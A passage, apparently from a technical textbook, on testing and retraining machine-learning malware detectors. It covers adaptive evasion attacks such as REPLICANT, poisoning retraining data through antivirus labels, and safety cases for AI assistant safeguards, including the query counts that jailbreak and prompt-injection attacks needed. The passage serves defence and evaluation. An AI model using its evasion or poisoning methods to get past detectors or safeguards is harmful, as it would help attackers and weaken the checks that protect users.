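upper limit on the success rate ≈ 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence

An upper limit on an attack's success rate applies only to the attack tested, on similar inputs and with the same budget. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, for example, attacking models that couldn't see their earlier attempts won none of 36 contests, which gives an upper limit of about 8%. When the same models could see those attempts, they won 36% of contests.

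Even a true attack success rate of 1% may be too high when attempts are easy to make, because an attacker can keep trying. Three hundred small variations on the same file give less evidence about that rate than 300 independent attempts, because the variations are likely to succeed or fail together.

Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works. A builder can show this only by checking every permitted change or by proving a guarantee, such as the one for monotone detectors. Otherwise, experiments can show only that capable people tried hard to evade the detector, within stated limits, and failed.

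### A results table for the mail scanner

The results below are invented. They use the scanner's threat model, including its definition of success, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The first row uses published examples of files that evaded other scanners. The other rows start with malware that this scanner catches in its original form.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Budget per file | Successes | 95% range | Cost at which half the files succeed |
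|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evasive files | None | One message | 0 of 300 | 0–1% | Not reached |
| Known malware, repacked with a common tool | None | One message | 24 of 300 | 5–12% | Not reached |
| Automated search on the live scanner | Verdict only | 1,400 messages over 14 days | 18 of 100 | 12–27% | Not reached |
| Automated search on a private copy | Scores | $10 of computing | 61 of 100 | 51–70% | $7 |
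| Automated search using the model's parameters | Everything | $10 of computing | 84 of 100 | 76–90% | $3 |
| Skilled tester | Everything | One working day | 9 of 10 | 60–98% | 3 hours |

A real report would add the name, version and settings of each tool, and a plot of success against budget for each search. It would also list apparent successes that should not be counted. For example, the search that used the model's parameters might have got 91 files past the scanner, but seven of those files no longer worked.

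A company that published only the first row could truthfully say that its scanner stopped every attack in the test. The second row is more useful for forecasting ordinary crime, and the remaining rows show what a more determined attacker could achieve. The range for the skilled tester is wide because ten files are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result shows that one person can evade the scanner repeatedly within a day.

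The last column includes tasks on which the search never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' median query counts leave these tasks out, which makes the harder defences appear to take fewer queries to break than they do. Counting each failure as taking more queries than the query budget avoids this problem.

### Does every defence fail against an unlimited attacker?

A builder may object that such tests are unfair, because almost any defence fails if the attacker has enough knowledge, time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. But a company choosing between two scanners also needs to know how hard each one is to break.

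Reporting how much effort a successful attack took answers much of this objection. In the Gemini test, the median successful attack took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with either prompting defence and 46 with PIGuard. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. The systems and goals differed too much for an exact comparison, but calling all of them "broken" would hide a very large difference in effort.

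The builder should report the effort needed for the first success separately from the effort needed to repeat it. The skilled tester in the table might spend three hours finding a disguise for one file and then apply it to the next hundred in minutes. Someone could also sell the disguise, or publish a tool that applies it, and everyone else would then need almost no effort. The average effort per file is therefore a reliable guide only if each file needs its own search.

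Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. The company should therefore report the results of the adaptive tests alongside the 90 malicious attachments that the mail scanner catches each day, with a separate count for each common kind of attack.

### From test results to a deployment decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describe how to make such a decision. The institute, a British government body, wrote them for safeguards against the misuse of advanced AI models, but they also suit other detectors. A developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, then lists the safeguards, collects evidence about them and plans regular reassessments. The developer then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence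 or review it.

Test results alone don't show how much protection is enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to use such results to judge whether an AI assistant's safeguards are sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the paper, presents its approach as one possible method in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

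The calculation starts with a list of harmful requests. Paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long that takes. If a misuser needs *r* answers, can use *Q* of them a day and loses *E*(*r*) days to evading the safeguards, then:

time needed = *r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*)

Suppose someone needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If the testers' results imply that evasion would add 40 days, it takes 60 days. If 30% of such people would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60 days, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 60 answers by a factor of six.

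The full model averages the chance of success over the lengths of time people are willing to persist, then multiplies the result by the expected number of attempts a year and the damage each success would cause. The developer compares this risk with the risk if the assistant were not available, and deploys the assistant only if the increase is below a limit set in advance.

Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more capable than the expected attackers and paid according to their success. They also test some safeguards separately to make testing practical. For example, when a tester's account would be banned, the developer leaves it open and adds the time a real user would need to get a new one.

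Testing continues after deployment, and the developer promises to correct the system within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a correction within a month would have come in time. Both figures are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with very uncertain inputs, and experts would have to estimate many of them, including how long attackers persist. Its main practical value may be that developers have to state those estimates to use it, so others can challenge them.

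The method doesn't transfer directly to the mail scanner because it assumes that an attacker needs many successes over weeks, whereas one delivered attachment can do serious damage within minutes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover such fast threats. The company can still follow the institute's five steps, with a simpler requirement.

Suppose the company decides before the test that the scanner passes if an attacker limited to the live scanner succeeds with fewer than 30% of files. The result is 18%, with a range of 12% to 27%, so the scanner passes. If the limit had been 20%, it would have fallen within the range, so the company would have needed to test more files. Attackers with a private copy succeed with far more than 30% of files. The company can run the scanner on its own servers, but it shouldn't distribute copies or remove the protections on employees'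 computers.

The reassessment plan has to allow for a disguise that suddenly works for every attacker. If they all used it, the scanner would deliver 100 malicious attachments a day instead of 10. At 500 units each, the extra 90 would cost 45,000 units a day, more than seven times the scanner's usual daily cost of 6,000. A month is far too long to wait for a correction at that cost, so the company should be able to block a newly reported disguise within hours. It should also repeat the adaptive tests whenever it changes the model.

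## Retraining without losing robustness

A malware detector that passes its tests will gradually become less accurate because malware and ordinary files both keep changing. Retraining it on recent files restores its accuracy, but the retrained detector may miss attacks that the old one caught. Attackers may also have supplied some of the files used for retraining.

### Telling drift from deliberate change

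Drift often has a cause unrelated to attacks, such as a supplier switching to new invoicing software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift from data corruption, such as a broken unpacking step that passes empty features to the model. Either can raise the error rate and set off the same alarm. Retraining is a sensible response to drift, but a model retrained on corrupted data only learns the fault.

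Changes made by attackers are harder to notice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that fraudsters change tactics while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. In the mail scanner's traffic, attackers' changes are hard to see even without such care, because malicious attachments are so rare. If every attacker adopted a new disguise overnight, only 100 of 1,000,000 attachments (0.01%) would change, while an update to a popular accounting program might change 20,000. An alarm that compares today's inputs with last month's will therefore be triggered mostly by changes in benign software.

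Some signs suggest that an attacker is evading the detector. Misses may rise within days of a new model's release or cluster just below the threshold, and an older version of the model or a detector built differently may still catch the missed files. None of these signs is conclusive, and McFadden and colleagues note that malware drift is partly evasion, because malware authors change their programs both to avoid detection and to improve them. The distinction still matters because retraining on recent labelled files usually corrects for drift, but an attacker working against the detector will respond to the retrained model.

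### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

The simplest policy is to retrain at fixed intervals. Suppose one retraining costs *R*, including labels and tests, a missed attachment costs *C*, and without retraining the number of daily misses grows by *g* each day. If the company retrains every *T* days, the average number of extra misses is *gT*/2, so:

cost per day = *R* / *T* + *C* × *g* × *T* / 2

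This is lowest when *T* = √(2*R* / (*C* × *g*)). With *R* at 20,000 units, *C* at 500 and daily misses rising by one every ten days, the best interval is about 28 days. If a new disguise spreads and daily misses rise by ten each day, the best interval falls to less than three days, so a schedule set for ordinary drift is far too slow for a successful attack.

The alternative is to retrain only when an alarm detects drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues compared the two policies on 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). They sorted each family's apps by date and split them into batches of 50. Their best alarm learns the region of feature space where most of one batch lies, then goes off when the ratio of apps outside that region to apps inside it changes by more than a set amount.

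A small neural network that never retrained was right 82.5% of the time. Retraining on every batch raised this to 96.7%, and retraining only when the alarm went off gave 94.9% with about 65% fewer retrainings. However, the models only had to distinguish between malware families, not between malware and benign apps. The alarm also monitored a stream that contained a single malware family, which an operator could assemble only after somebody had labelled the files. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose the models' settings using the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They didn't try retraining on every third batch, which would reduce retraining by about as much without an alarm.

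Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy. It retrains the model only if an alarm has gone off, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. If the alarm goes off but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts a person. Every new model has to pass a two-stage trial on part of the traffic, and if it fails, the old model returns.

They had predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but the prediction failed. On 13 data streams, no policy ranked significantly differently from theirs. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, policies that retrained often did best, and removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, the cautious policy beat constant retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining on four streams, but only within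 a limited range of penalties on each. The results show that caution delays improvements as well as mistakes, but they count every error equally and involve no attacker, so they provide little evidence about a release that lets one disguise through for everybody.

### Which files to label

Retraining needs labels, and getting them is often the most laborious part. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, note that labelling new malware takes either an expert who can reverse-engineer it or a slow sandbox run, and that neither scales. Active learning reduces this work by labelling only selected files, usually those with the least certain scores. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) tuned its detectors with a budget of 50 labels a month. *ActDroid* (2024) reported that active learning needed up to 76% less labelled data, and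 warned that design choices that assume labels arrive immediately can be wrong when labels are late.

Retraining with too few new labels can make a detector unusable when false positives must be rare. When Li and colleagues tried fewer than 500 new labels a month, the threshold needed for a low false-positive rate rose almost to the maximum score, and the detector flagged almost nothing. Labeling only the files the detector is uncertain about also misses malware that it classifies as benign with high confidence, so some of the files to label should be chosen in other ways.

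#### Inputs that never get a true label

Fraud labels arrive late because a bank usually learns of a fraud when the customer complains. Reliable labels can take weeks or months and are systematically incomplete, according to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026). According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay unrelated to both the model's verdict and the true label only makes the measured error rate out of date. A worse problem arises when the verdict determines which inputs get labels, because the measured rate is then biased.

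When a bank blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, because a blocked payment never leads to a complaint. A model retrained only on approved payments learns nothing about the kinds of payment it blocks, and it may go on refusing the same honest customers for years. The bank can estimate the missing labels from similar payments it approved. In a test by *SR-Fraud* (2026), rules chosen with such estimates raised the share of fraud caught by 12.3 percentage points over a fixed model, compared with 15.0 points when the true labels were available. The estimates were good enough for choosing rules but didn't show whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

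A random audit provides true labels for payments the bank would have refused. If the bank approves a random 1% of them, each audited payment counts as 100 in training and in the error estimates. Some of these payments will be fraudulent, so the bank might audit only small ones to limit its losses.

Blocked files are an easier problem for the mail scanner, because the company can open them in a sandbox without delivering them. The harder problem is finding the malicious files it delivers. A random sample of 1,000 delivered attachments a day would contain a missed malicious file about once every 100 days. The scanner logs about 9,000 of the attachments it delivers each day, and about five of those are malicious. Sampling 1,000 a day from the logged files instead would find up to 17 malicious files a month and keep four sandboxes busy.

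### Starting afresh or updating the old model

A cold start discards the old model and trains a new one on all the data the company keeps. A warm start continues training the old model on the new files. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* found that warm starts worked better than cold starts for neural networks trained with active learning. Warm starts also take less computation, but the model can become worse at detecting older malware, and anything harmful it learned may persist. With a cold start, the company can remove bad data before training so that it doesn't affect the new model.

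Neither method guarantees that the new model catches everything the old one did. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls the loss of an earlier detection a security regression. In its tests of models updated step by step, up to 3% to 6% of malware went from caught to missed after an update, which can happen even when average performance improves. A training method that penalises such changes roughly halved them. For the mail scanner, a 3% regression would let through about three of the 90 malicious attachments it used to catch each day, and criminals may still have those files.

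*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that images deliberately altered to fool a model could fail against the old version but succeed against its replacement, even when the update was meant to make the model more robust.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce:

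min over φ of E [ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; φ), *y*) ]

In the formula, *L* is the loss when a model *f* with parameters φ classifies the changed file *x*′, whose true label is *y*. Δ(*x*) is the set of changes the attacker can make to the original file *x*, and the inner maximum is the highest loss that any of those changes can cause. E averages this loss over the training examples, and the outer minimum gives the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

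Suppose the model gives a malicious file a 90% probability of being malware, but only 10% after an attacker adds harmless text. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss is 0.11 on the original file and 2.3 on the disguised version. Ordinary training uses the original, so the small loss changes the model little, while adversarial training uses the disguised version and changes the model more.

No program can try every change to a file, so in practice the model is trained on the worst version a search can find. This makes the model robust only against attacks like the ones the search finds, and only for the changes the defender thought to include in Δ(*x*).

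### What REPLICANT showed

REPLICANT, the attack that McFadden and colleagues published in August 2026, can also supply the inner search. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards tactics that work. At each step, it either adds a piece of code from a benign app to the malware or submits the result to the detector. It trains against a substitute detector built from different data, then can query the real target, which returns only labels, up to 20 times per app.

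McFadden and colleagues tested it on seven Android detectors and three sets of features. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, it succeeded 78.8% of the time and needed 7.4 queries on average. The success rate was 96.6% when the substitute had the same design and features as the target, and 73.0% when the design, the features and the year of the training data all differed. The best earlier attack averaged 65.2%. Random additions succeeded 59.4% of the time, which means much of the danger comes from being able to add code at all. The test used only malware that every detector caught in its original form.

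Apps that had fooled the substitute fooled the targets only 43.3% of the time when the attacker submitted them without further changes. The learned tactic carried over much better than the files it had produced. Replaying old attack files against a new model is therefore a weaker test than letting the attacker try again.

#### Hardening the detectors

McFadden and colleagues hardened each detector through 15 rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, a new white-box attacker learned to evade the current model, and the researchers added every evasive app it produced while learning to the detector's training data. With a fixed amount of training, the attackers stopped finding new evasive apps after about five rounds, so the researchers doubled the attackers' training every five rounds.

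On the most widely used set of features, hardening with REPLICANT reduced the success rate of white-box REPLICANT to 9.9% and that of an older white-box attack to 16.3%. After hardening with the older attack instead, REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time and the older attack 35.6%. The older attack always adds the piece of code that lowers the score most, so it produces similar examples each time, while REPLICANT's trial and error covers more of what an attacker might do. Hardening also lowered the average F1 in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8.

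They then followed the detectors over three years, updating some of them every month through active learning with 400 newly labelled apps. The F1 column shows F1 averaged over time, using area under time, and across all seven detectors.

| Maintenance | F1 over time | White-box attacks that succeed | Label-only attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
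| Hardening at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening at the start, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, with new attacks in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning raised the hardened detectors' F1 over time from 29.5 to 47.9, close to the 49.8 of active learning alone, but white-box attacks then succeeded 19.4% of the time instead of 0.1%. This is probably because the monthly updates contained no newly disguised malware, so each one moved the model back towards fitting ordinary files. Adding one round of attacks on the month's new malware to every update kept the attack success rate at 0.6% and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with active learning alone.

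The 0.6% is useful for comparing maintenance policies but shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the attackers in this test learned their tactics during the original training period and never updated them. Attackers who could practise against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, about a hundred times the 0.1% in the table.

#### New abilities for the attacker

How well hardening works also depends on what code the attacker can add. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half of the code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. As the researchers gradually let the attacker use the other pieces, the success rate rose to 91.3%. The detector had learned to resist particular additions, and it lost most of that resistance when the attacker could use others.

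This is the strongest argument for using a guarantee where one is available. The proof for a monotone detector such as MalSets covers every addition, including code nobody has seen yet, and retraining under attack left MalSets' F1 unchanged. Where no guarantee exists, the defender has to keep extending the list of changes used in training.

### Can a detector that adapts to drift be made robust?

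Li and colleagues studied the same question in April 2026 with a Windows malware detector that converts each file into an image and is designed to handle drift. During monthly retraining, one part of the network learns to classify old and new files, while another learns to predict from the network's internal representation whether a file is old or new. The first part also learns to make old and new files indistinguishable in that representation, so that what it learned from old malware applies to new malware. Each update used 500 new labels, and in a typical month 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

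They attacked it with a white-box method that slightly changed the image's pixels, without checking whether any working program would produce the altered image. They also used a black-box attack, MalGuise, which rewrote real programs without changing what they do and used the detector's scores to guide its search. The table gives results for the undefended detector and three hardened versions, averaged over five months and false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

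| Training | Pixel attacks that succeed | MalGuise attacks that succeed | Ordinary malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel attacks on old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise attacks on new files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise attacks on old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each kind of hardening helped only against the attack it targeted. When the attacker could change each pixel four times as much, the attack's success rate against the pixel defence rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training on larger changes reduced that to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of ordinary malware.

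The MalGuise results matter more to a defender because they involve real programs. Attacking only the new files was clearly better, since attacking the old ones too took 24 times as long and more than halved detection. The gain is less certain because the undefended rate of 12.9% varied widely between months, and some monthly comparisons used fewer than 100 files. The detector's false-positive rates are also at least five times the mail scanner's.

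Li and colleagues suggest training a separate model against each kind of attack and flagging a file if any of the models flags it. They haven't tested this, and the combined detector would produce every model's false alarms.

### Poisoning the retraining stream

Outsiders whose files end up in the training data normally can't choose the labels, which makes poisoning harder. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, show that this protection is weak when the labels come from antivirus products. Those products rely heavily on specific byte patterns, while a learned detector usually uses features of the whole file. A very small edit can therefore reverse the antivirus label while leaving the features almost unchanged, so the detector learns the wrong label for files that closely resemble the original.

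In one experiment, researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets and added up to 100 mislabelled near-copies of each to the training data of eight detectors. The labels came from 13 antivirus products, and a file counted as benign only if all 13 passed it. After retraining, the detectors misclassified 92.1% of the original targets. Average F1 on clean test files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

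The 100 copies for one target made up about 0.06% of the training data, but the copies for all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. With only five copies of each target, or 0.22% of the data in total, the detectors still misclassified 56% of the targets.

Yang and colleagues also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a public service that runs files through about 70 antivirus products. Alteration raised the average benign program from no detections to 26, well above the ten or so that many data sets treat as malicious. It lowered the average malware file from 52 detections to 29, still too many for the file to be labelled benign. The experiment shows a practical way to get an innocent program blocked, but the more dangerous attack, getting malware labelled benign, worked only with the 13 products in the laboratory. Both attacks depend on the victim collecting the attacker's files.

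Some training methods prolong the damage from poisoned data. Many detectors that learn continuously store old examples and replay them at each update to avoid forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a corrupted example in that store does harm again at every update. Other detectors reduce the need for labels by retraining on their own confident predictions. According to *ADAPT* (2025), which uses this method, poisoning can make such a detector reinforce its own mistakes, and defending against targeted poisoning remains an open problem.

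#### Limiting what a stranger can teach the model

Six published defences, most of which look for unusual training examples, left the poisoning attack's success rate between 82% and 87% in the test with 13 antivirus products. The poisoned files weren't unusual enough to stand out. Yang and colleagues instead recommend controls on how data enters training, but haven't measured how well these work.

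The company records where every file came from and treats public submissions as weaker evidence than files its own analysts have labelled. A public file with a disputed or recently changed label needs a sandbox run or a human check before the company trains on it.

A company can delay labeling a file for, for example, 30 days and then scan it again. Antivirus companies may have corrected their verdicts by then, and a sudden change in those verdicts is a warning sign. The delay also keeps the newest malware out of training, so the company needs a faster way to block it, such as a list of known malicious files.

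To limit the influence of repeated files on retraining, the company groups near-identical files and gives each group the weight of one file. Five copies were enough for the attack to succeed on 56% of Yang and colleagues' targets, so a cap of five copies would be too high. A separate cap on each source stops a single feed from dominating the training data, but an attacker can get around it by submitting through many accounts.

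Reducing the weight of a suspicious example can be safer than deleting it, because some suspicious examples are genuine. Apurba and colleagues studied a related system, in which a language model looks up stored examples of network traffic instead of training on them. They found that moving suspicious examples down the ranking worked better than removing them. This restored all of the system's original performance when 1% of the stored examples were poisoned, but only 57% when 30% were.

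### A month's cycle for the scanner

The company retrains the mail scanner every 28 days, and a separate process can block a newly reported disguise within hours. The results in the table are invented.

| Days | Step | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Select the data | 3,800 files labelled by the company's analysts, and 20,000 outside files in 6,000 groups of near-copies | Count each group as one file; hold back 150 files whose labels changed recently |
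| 5–8 | Train, with new attacks on the month's malware | First candidate | Test it |
| 9–11 | Replay 2,000 past attacks | The old model catches 1,900; the candidate catches 1,930 but misses 40 that the old one caught | Train again with other files from the same campaigns |
| 12 | Replay them against the second candidate | It misses five that the old model caught, all from a campaign that has ended | Accept, and block the five known files by hash |
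| 13–17 | Run new adaptive attacks with live-scanner access | 41 of 200 succeed (95% range 15–27%) | Pass, because the limit is 30% |
| 18 | Recheck the threshold on a day of benign mail | The old raw threshold would flag 0.14% | Refit the scale so that 0.5 again means 0.1% |
| 19–21 | Run in shadow | Nine malicious files caught that the old model missed, and two missed that it caught | Release |
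| 22–28 | Release to 1%, 10% and then all of the mail | False alarms as expected | Keep the old model ready |

The first candidate caught 30 more past attacks than the old model, so a builder who compared only the totals would have released it. The company keeps the replayed files out of training, because catching a memorized file isn't evidence of robustness. The adaptive attacks on days 13 to 17 start from scratch against the new model, because attackers could go on to make files that are harder to detect than the stored ones.

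Refitting the scale keeps the customers' thresholds meaningful from one release to the next. The company has to do this before the shadow run, in which the new model scores live mail without acting on it, so that both models have the same false-positive rate when it compares them. The analysts then need to examine only the attachments on which the models disagree.

A staged release reveals false alarms well but is poor at revealing misses. At 1% of traffic, the new model receives about 10,000 attachments a day and should produce about ten false alarms, so a fault that blocks hundreds is obvious within hours. But it receives only one malicious attachment a day, so a model that had lost half its detection rate would look much the same as a good one. Even at 10%, it would take several days to tell them apart. The company therefore leaves the old model running in shadow after the release and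 counts the malicious files that only the old one flags.

The stages also give attackers a brief advantage. While both models are in use, each may scan copies of a file sent to several employees, and the attacker needs to evade only one. This is one reason to keep the stages short. Another is the evidence from Sadeghian and colleagues that a trial period can do more harm than it prevents.

The company decides before the release what will trigger a rollback, such as more than 1,500 false alarms in a day or more than five malicious files that only the old model catches. A rollback must also restore the old model's threshold and the code that prepares its input, because a model that receives differently prepared features is effectively a new one. The company keeps the emergency blocks outside the model, so a rollback doesn't remove them.

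The next step depends on the cause. If the new model was simply worse, the company can correct it and try again, but if the data were corrupt, retraining has to wait until they are clean. Sadeghian and colleagues use separate waiting rules for the two cases. In a follow-up test, their system resumed retraining, while a system with a single fixed waiting period did not.

The company may discover poisoning only months later, when the previous model has also learned from the poisoned files. It therefore keeps the last 12 versions of the model and a list of the files used to train each one. If it finds a poisoned source, it can go back to the last version that was never trained on it, replay recent attacks to see which ones that version misses, and train a replacement from scratch without the source.
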